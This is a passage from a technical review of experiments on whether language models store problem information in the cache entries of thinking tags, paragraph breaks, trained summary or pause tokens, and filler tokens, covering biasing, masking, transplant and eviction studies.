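| Another closing tag added after the first | 4.4 | 761 | 73.3 |
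| A sentence before the tag saying that the answer follows | 0.1 | 444 | 74.6 |
| Model prevented from writing a closing tag in its answer | 0 | 2,189 | 69.4 |

Preventing the model from writing another tag made answers longer and less accurate, so the second tag results from continued reasoning rather than causing it. The announcing sentence almost eliminated second tags without changing the attention computation. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that an empty pair of thinking tags suppressed reasoning less effectively than a pair containing "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." The tag is evidently only one of several cues that the reasoning is over.

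The text before a tag can also change the tag's own entries. When the distilled 14-billion-parameter model ended its reasoning unaided on MATH-500, it had just written a boxed final answer in 78 percent of cases. In the DEER runs that later produced a second closing tag, a boxed answer came just before the second tag in 93 percent of cases but never just before the inserted one. An inserted tag may therefore hold a weaker end-of-reasoning signal than a tag the model writes itself, or the two tags may hold the same signal but receive different amounts of attention. Biasing can compensate for either problem, so its success doesn't show which one is responsible.

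### Weakening attention almost to zero

If attention to the tag promotes the move to an answer, weakening that attention should hinder the move. With a bias of −4, answers became longer, as expected, but the average rate of second closing tags unexpectedly fell from 16.3 to 13.3 percent.

That fall comes almost entirely from AIME 2024, the smallest benchmark, where the number of answers with a second tag dropped from 8 to 3 out of 30. The average gives each benchmark equal weight, so those five answers outweigh increases on other benchmarks. Across all 2,087 questions, there were 178 second tags without a bias, about 202 with a bias of −4 and about 32 with a bias of 4. Some of the longer AIME answers may also have reached the length limit before the model could write another tag.

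A bias of −4 doesn't completely remove the tag's influence. It lowers an attention weight of 0.01 to about 0.0002, but a weight of 0.9 only to 0.14. Koh and colleagues therefore extended the range down to −256, which effectively masks the tag. They did this for R1-Distill-14B on three benchmarks and for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Large negative biases left accuracy mostly unchanged but made second closing tags substantially more common and answers substantially longer.

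This is the closest published test to masking a thinking tag alone. If a model relied on the tag's cache entries for the content of its answer and had no other source, accuracy should have dropped sharply. But the question and the reasoning were still visible, and the longer answers gave the model room to repeat or complete the calculation. The result therefore fits well with the tag acting as a signal, but it doesn't rule out that the tag stores content the model can also get elsewhere.

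The two line breaks that the software placed after the inserted tag are another possible backup. The software seems to have processed them together with the reasoning, before it applied the bias. If so, the line breaks could attend to the tag normally, and later tokens could get a copy of its information from them. The bias would also not affect the first word of the answer, because the model predicts that word from the last line break. A complete test would mask the tag from the line breaks as well.

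### Where the bias reduces accuracy

For R1-Distill-14B with DEER, a bias of 4 slightly raised average accuracy but had opposite effects on two groups of questions. In the 178 cases where the model would have written a second closing tag, correct answers fell from 155 to 135. The losses were largest on school maths, from 37 to 30 out of 44, and on MATH-500, from 91 to 79 out of 99. Among the other 1,909 questions, correct answers rose from about 1,640 to about 1,686.

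Koh and colleagues attribute the losses to the exit rule, which had cut the model's reasoning short in these cases. The model was using the answer to finish that reasoning, and the bias stopped it from doing so. More attention to the tag didn't make up for the missing steps. This is weak evidence against the idea that the inserted tag held a usable result, although the bias also took attention away from the reasoning the model had already written.

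Some of the gains may come more from the model finishing its answer than from better calculation. In one geometry problem, the model reached the limit of 8,192 tokens without giving its final answer in the required format, and the scorer marked it wrong. With the bias, the model gave the correct answer in 24 tokens. In another problem, the bias made the model repeat "Wait, let me continue" until it reached the limit. Both changes in the score could happen even if the tag held no information about the problem.

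The bias had a weaker effect in QwQ-32B than in R1-Distill-14B. Part of the difference in the main results comes from QwQ-32B receiving a bias of 2 and R1-Distill-14B a bias of 4, but a difference remains when both receive the same bias. The table shows how many of the answers that had a second closing tag without the bias still had one with it, pooled over all five benchmarks with DEER.

| Model | Bias of 2 | Bias of 4 |
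|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-14B | 97 of 178 (54%) | 26 of 178 (15%) |
| QwQ-32B | 298 of 391 (76%) | 198 of 391 (51%) |

QwQ-32B also wrote another closing tag in 60 percent of cases when the software gave it an empty pair of thinking tags. The rate was close to zero for the other models. Koh and colleagues suggest that QwQ-32B learned this as a writing pattern that more attention to the first tag can't fully suppress.

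### Why these results support a signal and don't test storage

The bias mainly affected when the reasoning stopped and how long the answer was, as expected from a phase signal. A signal identical for every problem could explain both effects. The controls at other positions support this explanation, as does the effect of inserting a second tag, which gives later tokens another copy of much the same signal.

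Whether the tag stores a result is a separate question, because a stored result would normally match the reasoning. If the tag held "22" and the reasoning also gave 22, making later tokens attend more to the tag should not change the answer.

An experimenter could combine the bias with mean replacement by replacing the inserted tag's entries with the average for closing tags across many kinds of problem, then applying the same bias of 4. If second closing tags became as rare as with the original entries, the effect would depend only on what closing tags have in common. If the average entries reduced second closing tags less, the signal might depend on the context, such as whether the reasoning looks complete.

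### The first word after the opening tag

There is less evidence on the opening tag. Zhang and colleagues found that answer tokens attend little to it, and Koh and colleagues found no clear effect from increasing that attention. Both studies looked only at the answer, but the tag could have its main effect while the model is reasoning.

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Opening*, studied the first word of the reasoning, which comes right after the opening tag. Distilled DeepSeek-R1 models usually begin with "Okay", "Alright", "First" or "To", and they reason for much longer after "Okay" or "Alright" than after the other two. The first word varies between runs, so it isn't a marker in the sense used here, but the study shows that a single position near the start of the reasoning can affect text hundreds of tokens later.

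The first word might matter only because it changes the text right after it. To test this, Liu and colleagues took existing reasoning, changed the first word, kept the next 199 tokens the same and let the model continue. The table gives the average number of remaining reasoning tokens on GSM8K problems.

| Model | Long opening kept | Changed to "To" | Changed to "First" | Short opening kept | Changed to "Okay" |
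|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1,461 | 419 | 525 | 48 | 510 |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,019 | 483 | 347 | 43 | 75 |
| Distill-Llama-8B | 1,348 | 683 | 666 | 47 | 235 |

Accuracy fell by at most about 3 percentage points when the change shortened the reasoning, so the edits didn't simply break the model. The effect must have come through the model's internal states, because the text after the first word was the same. But later tokens could have attended to the first word directly or to intermediate tokens whose cache entries had changed with it.

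To test the direct route, Liu and colleagues first looked for the places where the first word mattered most. At each position in the reasoning, they compared the model's next-token probabilities after "First" and after "Okay", with all the text in between held fixed. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

$$J_t = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, m_t) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p'_t \,\|\, m_t), \qquad m_t = \tfrac12 (p_t + p'_t)$$

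Here $p_t$ and $p'_t$ are the two distributions at position $t$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The most sensitive tenth of positions accounted for about 69 to 82 percent of the total difference. These positions tended to attend more strongly to the first word.

They then masked the first word at every layer and head, but only for positions where $J_t$ exceeded a threshold. Across three models and two maths datasets, this reduced the difference in length between reasoning that began with "First" and reasoning that began with "Okay" by 51 to 96 percent. As a control, they masked the first word for every third position. This narrowed the gap less in every combination of model and dataset, even though it affected 33 percent of positions, compared with about 1 to 23 percent for the targeted masks.

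The targeted masks narrowed the difference in length between reasoning that began with "Okay" and reasoning that began with "First", so general damage is an unlikely explanation. Depending on the model and dataset, the "Okay" reasoning became shorter, the "First" reasoning became longer, or both. The remaining difference may come from information copied into intermediate tokens or from the influence of less sensitive positions.

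In a second intervention, Liu and colleagues kept the original first word but replaced the next-token probabilities at the sensitive positions with those from the run with the other word. This also changed the reasoning length substantially, in both directions. Direct attention to the first word therefore seems to influence a few word choices, which then affect how long the reasoning lasts.

An experimenter could adapt this method to the opening tag. Because the tag is the same in every run, they would have to hold the text fixed and compare the tag's original entries with those from a different question. They would then mask the positions where the next-token probabilities changed. This would test whether the opening tag carries any information about the question into the reasoning, which existing studies have not settled.

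### The missing experiment

The most important missing test is a transplant at a closing tag that the model has written itself. The matched pairs from Zhang and colleagues are a good starting point because the two texts in each pair have the same length and the experimenter knows both answers. For the pentagon question, the experimenter would replace the closing tag's key-value entries at every layer with those from the hexagon run, then check whether the answer changes from 5 to 6.

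Because the line breaks after the tag may hold a copy of its information, there should be at least three versions of the transplant:

- Replace only the tag's entries, after the model has processed the following line breaks.
- Replace the tag's entries before the model processes those line breaks, so that they can take up the donor's information.
- Replace the entries of the tag and the following line breaks together.

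An effect in the third version but not the first would suggest that the line breaks hold the information or a backup copy of it. Each version should run once with the reasoning visible to the answer tokens and once with it masked from them. When the reasoning is masked, the question should be masked too, because the model can produce the answer from the word "pentagon" alone.

A null result would be informative only with enough pairs. If transplants between 300 independent pairs produced no answers that followed the donor, the 95 percent upper limit on the true rate would be about 1 percent. With 30 pairs, the limit would be about 10 percent, so the test could miss a fairly common effect. These limits would apply only to the models and kinds of problem tested.

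A second transplant could let the model finish its reasoning and write a closing tag, then copy that tag's entries to a closing tag inserted early in the same reasoning, after rotating the keys to the new position. If the model then wrote a second closing tag less often, that would suggest that a natural tag's entries hold a stronger end-of-reasoning signal. But they might also hold the finished answer, which could let the model stop sooner. Using a natural tag from a different problem would control for this, because its entries should hold the signal without the right answer.

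## What tests on paragraph breaks, separators and trained summary tokens have found

A model normally writes its closing thinking tag once, but a long reasoning trace can contain hundreds of paragraph breaks. If the cached entries of each break summarised the text before it, the model could still continue after most of that text was removed from its cache. Models trained to store summaries in chosen tokens rely on those tokens' entries. For models without such training, the evidence mostly shows that delimiters attract attention, and no published test seems to have isolated what a single delimiter's entries contribute.

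### Training a model to use separators

The idea that separators hold summaries goes back at least to December 2024, when *SepLLM* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) described it. In attention maps of Llama-3-8B-Instruct working on a school maths problem, commas and full stops received more attention than nouns and verbs. Chen and colleagues inferred that the model compresses each segment of text into the separator that ends it.

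They turned this idea into an attention mask that lets each token attend only to the first few tokens of the text, all earlier separators and the nearest $n$ tokens. With this mask and no further training, Llama-3-8B used less than half its usual cache on GSM8K and solved about as many problems. They also trained two small Pythia models with the mask, one from scratch. Training with the mask rewards a model for storing information useful for predicting later text in the separators.

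Chen and colleagues take the result without training as support for their idea, but the mask also keeps the nearest tokens, which may be most of what a short maths problem requires. To show that the separators matter, an experimenter would have to keep the same number of other tokens in their place and find that accuracy falls. Even in the trained models, information can bypass the separators by moving from a token to a later neighbour at each layer, so over $L$ layers it can travel roughly $L \times n$ tokens.

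### The same summary with different cached entries

In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether cached entries carry information beyond the words. They trained models to reason in blocks and to write a short summary, called a memento, after each block. In the training data, a block averages about 1,150 tokens and a memento about 194. Once the memento is complete, the software deletes the block from the cache, and the model continues from the question and the mementos.

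The model computes a memento's keys and values while it can still attend to the block, so they could hold details that the memento doesn't mention. The experiment compares two ways of continuing:

1. The model writes a block and its memento, with the block visible throughout.
2. In the normal condition, the software deletes the block and keeps the memento's original entries.
3. In the restart condition, the software deletes the block and the memento's entries. The model then processes the question and the mementos again without the block, which gives the same words new entries.
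4. The model writes the next block.

At step 4 of the first cycle, the model has the same words available in both conditions, and the block is gone in both. If the memento states a formula, the model can still read it after a restart. The restart removes anything the original entries had taken from the block beyond the memento's words. Any difference in what the model writes next must therefore come from the entries.

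The trained Qwen3-8B model solved 66.1 percent of the problems in AIME 2024 with its original entries and 50.8 percent with recomputed entries, a fall of 15.3 percentage points. It attempted each of the benchmark's 30 problems 64 times in the normal condition but only 8 times in the restart condition. Random variation between attempts gives the difference a standard error of at most about 3.4 points, so this variation is unlikely to explain the fall, but the result covers only one model and one small set of problems.

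After the first restart, the model may write a different second block and a different memento for it. The 15-point gap includes the effects of all these later changes in wording, so it also doesn't measure what a single memento's entries hold.

Distribution shift may explain part of the fall. During the last stage of training, the model always used mementos whose entries it had computed with the block in view, so recomputed entries differed from those it had trained on. A useful control would be to train a second model on recomputed entries. If it did as well as the first, the original entries would not be necessary, even though the first model relied on them.

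The experiment changes the entries of the whole memento, so it can't separate the effect of the words from that of the special tokens around them. In the Qwen3 models, the token that marks the end of each block also stays in the cache after the software deletes the block, and it's unclear whether a restart removes that token's original entries. Kontonis and colleagues say that a restart discards the whole cache, but they also describe the software as rewinding only to the start of the memento. If the end-of-block token kept its original entries, it could still pass on information from the block, and the 15 points would understate the effect.

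To see what the entries contain, Kontonis and colleagues planted a random five-digit passcode in the second block of existing reasoning traces and trained a probe to recover each digit from a memento's keys and values. The mementos' text had nothing to do with the passcode.

| Memento | Could attend to the passcode? | Digits recovered, Qwen3-8B | Digits recovered, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | No, it came before | 10% (chance) | 10% (chance) |
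| Second | Yes | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| Third | No, the block was gone | 26.7% | 23.0% |

The third memento could only have got the digits from entries the model computed while the passcode was still visible. A tiny four-layer model showed a similar pattern. During training, its task accuracy rose from 77 to 95 percent, while the share of digits recovered stayed at 17 to 19 percent. Kontonis and colleagues conclude that the architecture creates this channel, so the model does not have to learn it. That conclusion applies to what a probe can recover. The evidence that a model uses the channel is the 15-point fall, which comes from a model trained with the channel.

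### Pause tokens that replace 512 tokens of reasoning

*ABRIDGEKV* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes reasoning in the cache entries of learned pause tokens rather than in written text. After every 512 tokens of reasoning, the model processes a set of pause tokens that can attend to the whole block. The software then deletes the block's own entries and keeps, on average, 128 pause-token entries per layer. The reasoning remains readable as text, but later tokens can get information about the block only through the pause tokens' cache entries.

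Cai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base in this way and tested it on 446 competition problems, with eight attempts at each. It scored 43.0 percent, against 43.8 percent for a model trained on the same data with a full cache. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −2.3 to +0.8 points, so compressing the cache may not have lowered the score.

They then tested whether a block's pause tokens hold that block's content. They inserted a sentence into one block that defined a random four-digit value, then asked for the value one, two, four or eight blocks later. Over 372 cases, the model recalled it 73 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for the full-cache model. The rate did not decline with distance, and it was zero when they removed that block's pause-token entries.

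Tests on the model's own numbers gave a similar result. When the next block reused a number from the block under test, the model gave the number's later digits a probability of 0.99. The probability fell to about 0.69 when Cai and colleagues removed the block's pause-token entries or replaced them with another block's. If the pause tokens had mainly absorbed surplus attention, another block's entries should have worked better than none. The remaining 0.69 may come from the number's visible first digit or from other text that determines the number. Cai and colleagues don't report whether the probability moved towards numbers from the other block. Such a shift would have been stronger evidence for storage.

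LightThinker, an earlier method, compresses at paragraph breaks. These might seem better places to compress than every 512th token, because a thought often ends there. Cai and colleagues retrained LightThinker on their own data for comparison.

| Model | When it compresses | Entries kept per 512 tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | Never | 512 | 43.8% |
| AbridgeKV | Every 512 tokens | 128 on average | 43.0% |
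| Same number of entries in every layer | Every 512 tokens | 128 | 41.5% |
| As above, with pause tokens positioned after the block | Every 512 tokens | 128 | 35.3% |
| LightThinker | At each paragraph break, about every 53 tokens | 97 | 33.3% |

Cai and colleagues' results suggest that LightThinker's deficit comes more from how it numbers positions than from its small units of text, although they attribute most of it to the small units. AbridgeKV gives its pause tokens position numbers inside the block they replace. Numbering them after the block, as LightThinker does, lowered AbridgeKV's score by 6.2 points. LightThinker scored only 2 points below that version, even though it also kept fewer entries. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether paragraph breaks are good or bad places to compress.

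### Delimiters in models without this training

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DynSplit-KV*, score how important each delimiter is, but the score doesn't measure what the delimiter's entries hold. It looks at the eight tokens after a delimiter and compares their attention to two stretches of text:

$$s_i = \text{average}\Big(\sum_{k \in \text{last } 128} p_k \;-\; \sum_{k \in \text{earlier}} p_k\Big)$$

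The average covers all layers, heads and the eight tokens. The first stretch is the 128 tokens ending at the delimiter, and the second is everything before them. Suppose the eight tokens give 0.5 of their attention to the first stretch, 0.3 to the second and the rest to one another. The score is then 0.2, whether the delimiter receives 0.4 of the attention or 0.001.

A high score means the text after the delimiter depends mostly on recent text, which makes the delimiter a good place to cut. Ye and colleagues use the scores to divide the cache into blocks, then look up tokens by block. When they reversed the order of importance, accuracy fell by up to 28.6 percent on some datasets, so the choice of cuts matters to their method. They tested the method mainly on long documents rather than long reasoning.

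Liu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Think in Sentences*, added an artificial delimiter after every sentence. For four models (Llama3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3), they relied only on examples in the prompt. With these examples, Qwen2-7B's score rose from 73.9 to 81.7 percent on GSM8K and from 38.1 to 50.6 percent on DROP, a reading test. The gains were mostly smaller in the two larger models, and two of the sixteen comparisons showed slight losses.

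Liu and colleagues also finetuned a fifth model, Llama3-8B-Base, on text with the delimiters inserted. It did better on all seven benchmarks than the same model finetuned on ordinary text. Because the model was trained with the delimiters, this result belongs with the trained cases. They also cite attention maps as evidence that delimiters capture more information than normal tokens, but attention maps alone can't show that. The gains have other possible explanations. Like filler, a delimiter adds a position for computation, and it may encourage the model to write in clearer steps. In the prompting tests, artificial delimiters such as "####" helped more reliably than a newline or full stop. Clear formatting would explain that at least as well as storage in ordinary punctuation would.

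### Deleting reasoning tokens at random

Eviction methods, which delete cache entries to save memory, usually score each token and keep the ones that seem most useful. In *Random Attention* (September 2026), Wang, Qiu and colleagues kept the prompt and the newest tokens and chose the other tokens to keep at random, with a separate draw for every layer and head. The table compares this method with the best of four scoring rules on each test, at roughly fourfold compression. The AIME results pool the problems from 2025 and 2026.

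| Model and benchmark | Full cache | Best scoring rule | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 93.9% | 86.4% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME | 64.2% | 59.6% | 61.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning, MATH-500 | 92.2% | 90.9% | 91.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning, AIME | 67.7% | 64.3% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, MATH-500 | 95.0% | 88.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME | 71.5% | 68.0% | 66.4% |

Random eviction did significantly better than individual scoring rules in 31 of 60 comparisons and significantly worse in one, but it was still less accurate than keeping the full cache. When the prompt was not protected from eviction, Qwen3-4B's score on MATH-500 fell from 87.4 to 45.9 percent.

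SnapKV, a rule that keeps heavily attended tokens, scored 82.9 percent on MATH-500 with Qwen3-4B even when it kept the prompt, 4.5 points below random selection. If delimiters attract a lot of attention, SnapKV should keep more of them than random selection does, so its lower score is indirect evidence against the idea that delimiters hold irreplaceable summaries.

Wang and colleagues attribute their result to redundancy. Models restate values they are still using, so a value usually appears in several places in the text. Each head also stores its own entries for every token. When the researchers used the same random positions in every head, accuracy on MATH-500 changed by at most 0.3 points, which suggests that the copies in the text were enough on that benchmark.

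Researchers planted a value that appeared only once in a reasoning trace and controlled which of Qwen3-4B's eight key-value heads kept it. The model recalled the value in 3 percent of trials with the best single head, 60 percent with the best two, and 99 percent with all eight. An experimenter who restores a marker's entries in one head at a time could therefore miss information that the model reads from several heads together.

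The redundancy explanation predicts that random eviction should fail when a fact is stated once and needed much later. In a test where the model had to recall a passcode after 57 rounds of eviction, random eviction never succeeded, as predicted, while a rule that favours unusual keys succeeded 84 percent of the time. If a head keeps 1,024 old tokens and evicts at random after every 128 new ones, a token has a 1,024/1,152 chance of surviving one round and only about a 0.001 chance of surviving 57.

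Redundancy probably explains much of the result, but a model could also recompute a lost value. Cai and colleagues saw signs of this when they applied random eviction to their own full-cache model. On 60 problems, it lost 11.7 points, and 53 percent of its attempts ran to the length limit. It lost 19.8 points when they instead kept the tokens with the most accumulated attention. Their random-eviction result doesn't directly conflict with that of Wang and colleagues, because the two tests used different models, budgets and methods of randomly selecting tokens.

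### Surviving entries can pass on deleted text

Random eviction may also succeed because the surviving entries were computed before the eviction and already contain information from the deleted tokens. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, tested this with a cache that kept only the latest 512 tokens. They put a secret code early in a prompt, followed it with filler text and a question about the code, and scored the model's choice among four answers. As a control, the model processed only the last 512 tokens from scratch. As in the *MEMENTO* experiment, the words were the same in both cases, but the control's entries could not contain information from earlier text.

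In one version, the code's own entries left the cache just before the model processed the last token of the prompt. Mistral-7B still chose correctly in 95 percent of trials and Meta's Muse Glimmer in 98 percent. Llama-3.1-8B scored 79 percent, and two small Qwen models scored 30 and 35 percent. Chance was 25 percent. When the code was eight tokens further back, Mistral and Muse Glimmer scored 89 and 96 percent, Llama scored 56 percent, and the Qwen models were near chance.

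The question was roughly ten tokens long, so in the first version nearly all of its tokens could attend directly to the code, and the last token could then get the code from the others. In the second version, the code had become inaccessible by about the time the question began. The high scores in that version suggest that the filler text or the first word or two of the question had already picked up the code.

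Mistral and Muse Glimmer are also the only two of the five models that limit attention in some or all layers to a window of recent tokens. Training with this limit may have led them to pass information forward. DeLise and Cromelin treat this as an association to test, since the five models differ in other ways too.

An experimenter could test how much this relay contributes under random eviction by recomputing the surviving entries from the surviving text alone. The test would need to keep blocks of consecutive tokens, because scattered single tokens would be gibberish. Wang and colleagues found that keeping random blocks of up to 64 tokens worked as well on MATH-500 as keeping scattered ones, and such blocks would mostly remain readable. If accuracy fell after recomputation, the original entries had probably been carrying information from the deleted text, although the gaps between blocks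 could also lower accuracy somewhat.

### What eviction can show about a single marker

Random eviction at fourfold compression rarely removes a paragraph break completely. If each of eight heads in a layer independently keeps a random quarter of the tokens, the chance that all eight lose a particular break is $0.75^8$, or about 10 percent. Eviction is also random across layers, so the break is even less likely to be lost from all of them.

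Because the cache holds so many copies, accuracy after eviction doesn't show whether any particular deleted entry was important.

Eviction results provide even less evidence about thinking tags. If the prompt template supplies the opening tag, the rule that protects the prompt from eviction also protects the tag. When the answer begins, the closing tag is among the newest tokens, which Wang and colleagues also keep.

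Random eviction could still test individual markers if the experimenter recorded which positions were deleted each time. Using one fixed reasoning text, they would repeatedly delete a random set of positions in every layer and head and let the model answer. Comparing the answers when a certain paragraph break survived with those when it didn't would give that break's average effect in a cache with other entries also missing. If the model was right 87 percent of the time and the break survived in a quarter of the trials, about 24,000 answers would estimate this effect with a standard error of half a percentage point. Estimating an average effect across many breaks would take fewer answers. The same trials would also give an estimate for every ordinary token in the text, so the experimenter could check whether paragraph breaks matter more than the words around them.

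## What tests on filler tokens have found

Closing tags and paragraph breaks come after written reasoning, so any information in their cache entries may also be in the text. Filler tokens avoid this complication. The experimenter puts a fixed sequence, such as a row of dots or "1 2 3 4 5", between the question and the answer and tells the model to answer immediately. The sequence is the same for every problem and the experimenter chooses its length, so neither its wording nor its length carries information about the problem. Any such information in the filler's cache entries must have come from the model attending to the question, and the question is the only other place it is available to later tokens.

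Tests on filler tokens provide the best evidence so far that a model without special training stores information about a problem at meaningless tokens and uses it. They also show that filler can help even when its cache entries can't contain any information about the problem.

### What extra tokens can and can't add

Filler tokens, such as dots, let a model do more computation in parallel, but they don't allow a longer chain of dependent steps than the number of layers permits. *The Temporal Residual* (Cai, Zhu and Arora, 2026) explains why. Attention at a given layer reads what lower layers computed at earlier tokens, so information can only move up the network as it moves forward in the text. The final state of one dot therefore never reaches the early layers of the next. Written reasoning allows longer chains because each word the model writes goes back into the first layer as input.

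*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that adding pause tokens, which are processed in parallel, enlarges the set of functions that models with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can compute. In its experiments, two-layer models struggled to learn whether a string contains an odd number of ones unless they had pause tokens. The proof does not show whether a particular language model uses its filler tokens.

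### From no benefit to a benefit without training

Evidence from 2023 suggested that filler tokens don't improve accuracy. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced the written reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest reasoning they had sampled for the question. Accuracy didn't rise on any of eight multiple-choice tasks, and it dropped slightly on some. However, these tasks left little room for filler to help, since even written reasoning raised accuracy by more than 5 points on only one of them.

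Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that models can learn to use filler. With suitable training data, their models did better with dots on certain problems that split into parallel parts. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt reported that recent commercial models benefit from filler without such training. *Reading Between the Dots* summarises his findings. In one, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18 to 34 percent on questions that chain three facts.

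### Accuracy gains in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2

Commercial models don't give outsiders access to their caches, so *Reading Between the Dots* looked for the effect in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Each prompt included five solved examples containing filler. For one-fact addition, the researchers kept only facts that the model could usually recall when asked directly, so failures on that task mostly reflect trouble using a fact. The table gives accuracy without and with filler.

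| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | The atomic number of silicon plus 62 | 54% → 72% | Not tested |
| Two-fact addition | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of a name | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Equations | A value that depends on earlier variables | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% (easier version) |

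Filler changed more of DeepSeek V3's answers on two-fact addition than the net gain of about 3 points suggests. It turned about 9 percent of answers from wrong to right, so it must also have turned about 6 percent from right to wrong.

Dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet worked about equally well as filler on one-fact addition, but scrambling the numbers or letters lowered accuracy by about 10 points. The order shouldn't matter if filler only provides space for computation. Filler placed before the question gave no benefit. That makes sense if filler tokens have to attend to the question, since the causal mask prevents them from attending to later text. The result also counts against the idea that any extra tokens help by absorbing surplus attention, because tokens before the question could do that too.

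### A reasoning model with an empty thinking block

Unlike DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5 is a reasoning model, so the researchers suppressed its written reasoning by prefilling an opening thinking tag immediately followed by a closing one. On 1,000 problems per task, filler tokens raised its accuracy from 39 to 48 percent on two-fact addition and from 31 to 46 percent on the equations.

In a separate test, Kimi K2.5 wrote the filler itself. It followed the format in 927 of 1,300 attempts, and in most of the others it skipped the dots and answered immediately. In the attempts that followed the format, accuracy on the equations was 28.7 percent without filler, 39.2 percent with 25 dots and 45.8 percent with 25 counting tokens. Excluding the failed attempts could bias the comparison if the model skipped the dots more often on some problems than others, but the gains are close to those with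 prefilled filler.

The empty thinking block makes this case the closest to the thinking tags discussed in earlier sections. In the standard prompt, the filler is part of the user's message, so the two tags apparently come between the filler and the answer and could pass information from one to the other. The researchers didn't transplant any cache entries in Kimi K2.5, so nobody has tested whether the tags do this.

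### Transplanting the filler's entries

The transplants used DeepSeek V3, with its weights compressed to 4 bits to fit on three graphics processors. Attention measurements gave a reason to expect an effect. At layer 40, without filler, the position that produces the answer gave 15.8 percent of its attention to the question. With filler, it gave 3 to 4 percent to the question and 13 to 18 percent to the filler, which itself attended to the question.

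For one-fact addition, the researchers made 500 pairs of problems that add the same number to different facts. For example, the recipient's problem might be silicon's atomic number plus 62, which is 76, and the donor's tungsten's plus 62, which is 136. They transplanted the donor's filler entries into the recipient at every layer, then let the model produce the next token. If the filler holds the fact, the recipient's answer should move towards 136, even though its question is still about silicon.

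With 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among all tokens, and the model gave it as its answer in 13 percent of pairs. In pairs where the donor run was correct and the recipient run was wrong, the rate was 22 percent. The effect also appeared with counting filler and grew with the number of filler tokens.

A similar test used the equations, where the model has to compute the hidden value and can't retrieve it from memory. In one example, the variable `cad` is 79 and the question asks for twice `cad` minus 29, so the answer is 129. A donor in which `cad` was 60 would push the recipient towards 91. Over 409 such pairs with 100 dots, the donor's answer moved from rank 236 to rank 15. The transplant changed the recipient's answer in 34.7 percent of pairs, but produced the donor's answer in only 6.4 percent. About four in five of the changed answers were therefore wrong but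 didn't match the donor's.

### Twelve positions out of 53

Two-fact addition allowed a finer test, because the two addends appear at different places in the filler. To find those places, the researchers used the logit lens, which converts a token's internal state directly into word probabilities. They marked a position for an addend if that addend was the most likely number there, at one or more layers, in more than 15 percent of correctly answered examples. They then built pairs of problems that differed in only one addend and transplanted different parts of the filler from one problem to the other.

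| Addend that differs | Positions transplanted | Improvement in the donor answer's rank | Donor's answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | All 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
| First | 12 where it is readable | 65 | 4.4% |
| First | The other 41 | 12 | 0% |
| Second | All 53 | 58 | 2.8% |
| Second | 16 where it is readable | 49 | 1.1% |
| Second | The other 37 | 12 | 0.2% |

The 12 positions account for 93 percent of the improvement in rank for the first addend, and the remaining 41 positions do little. The researchers chose the positions from the readout, before considering the transplant results, so they did not select the edits that happened to work. But rank overstates how close the 12 positions come to matching the whole filler. They produced the donor's answer only about 60 percent as often as the whole filler did, and for the second addend the 16 positions did so about 40 percent as often. Both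 ratios are uncertain because the underlying percentages are small.

The region has 53 positions but only 50 dots, so it apparently includes the label "Filler:" before them. In a version with ten dots, the first addend was most readable at that label rather than at a dot. The label is the same in every prompt, so it is as uninformative as the dots, but the model may use it because it's the first position after the question.

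### How strong the transplant evidence is

The two runs contain the same filler text, so the cache entries must have carried the donor's fact. General damage from the edit often corrupted the answer, but it is a poor explanation for this result. An edit that only weakened the model's preference among numbers would not be expected to put one particular number at rank 11.

Tracking the rank of a third answer that belongs to neither problem would be a useful extra control. Transplants between two runs with the same hidden value but different text would show how many of the corrupted answers result from the editing itself. The names of facts also differ in length, so the filler may sit at slightly different positions in the two runs, and the paper doesn't describe correcting the keys for this. Such a mismatch could corrupt some answers but wouldn't favour the donor's answer.

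The rate of complete swaps could be low even if the stored value matters a lot. The recipient's question remained visible, so the model could have retrieved silicon's number again, which would conflict with the value in the transplanted filler. The paper also doesn't say whether the model reprocessed the tokens between the filler and the answer, such as the label "Answer:", after the transplant. If it didn't, those tokens kept cache entries computed from the recipient's own filler.

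The result also doesn't show how much of the gain in accuracy comes from storage. To measure that, an experimenter would have to keep the dots but stop them from storing the fact.

### The benefit depends on the words, the task and the model

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 17 kinds of filler sequence, from digits of pi to lists of fruits, and compared 13 models using the numbers 1 to 100 as filler. The models had to multiply four-digit numbers or evaluate nested arithmetic expressions after seeing ten solved examples.

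| Model | Arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
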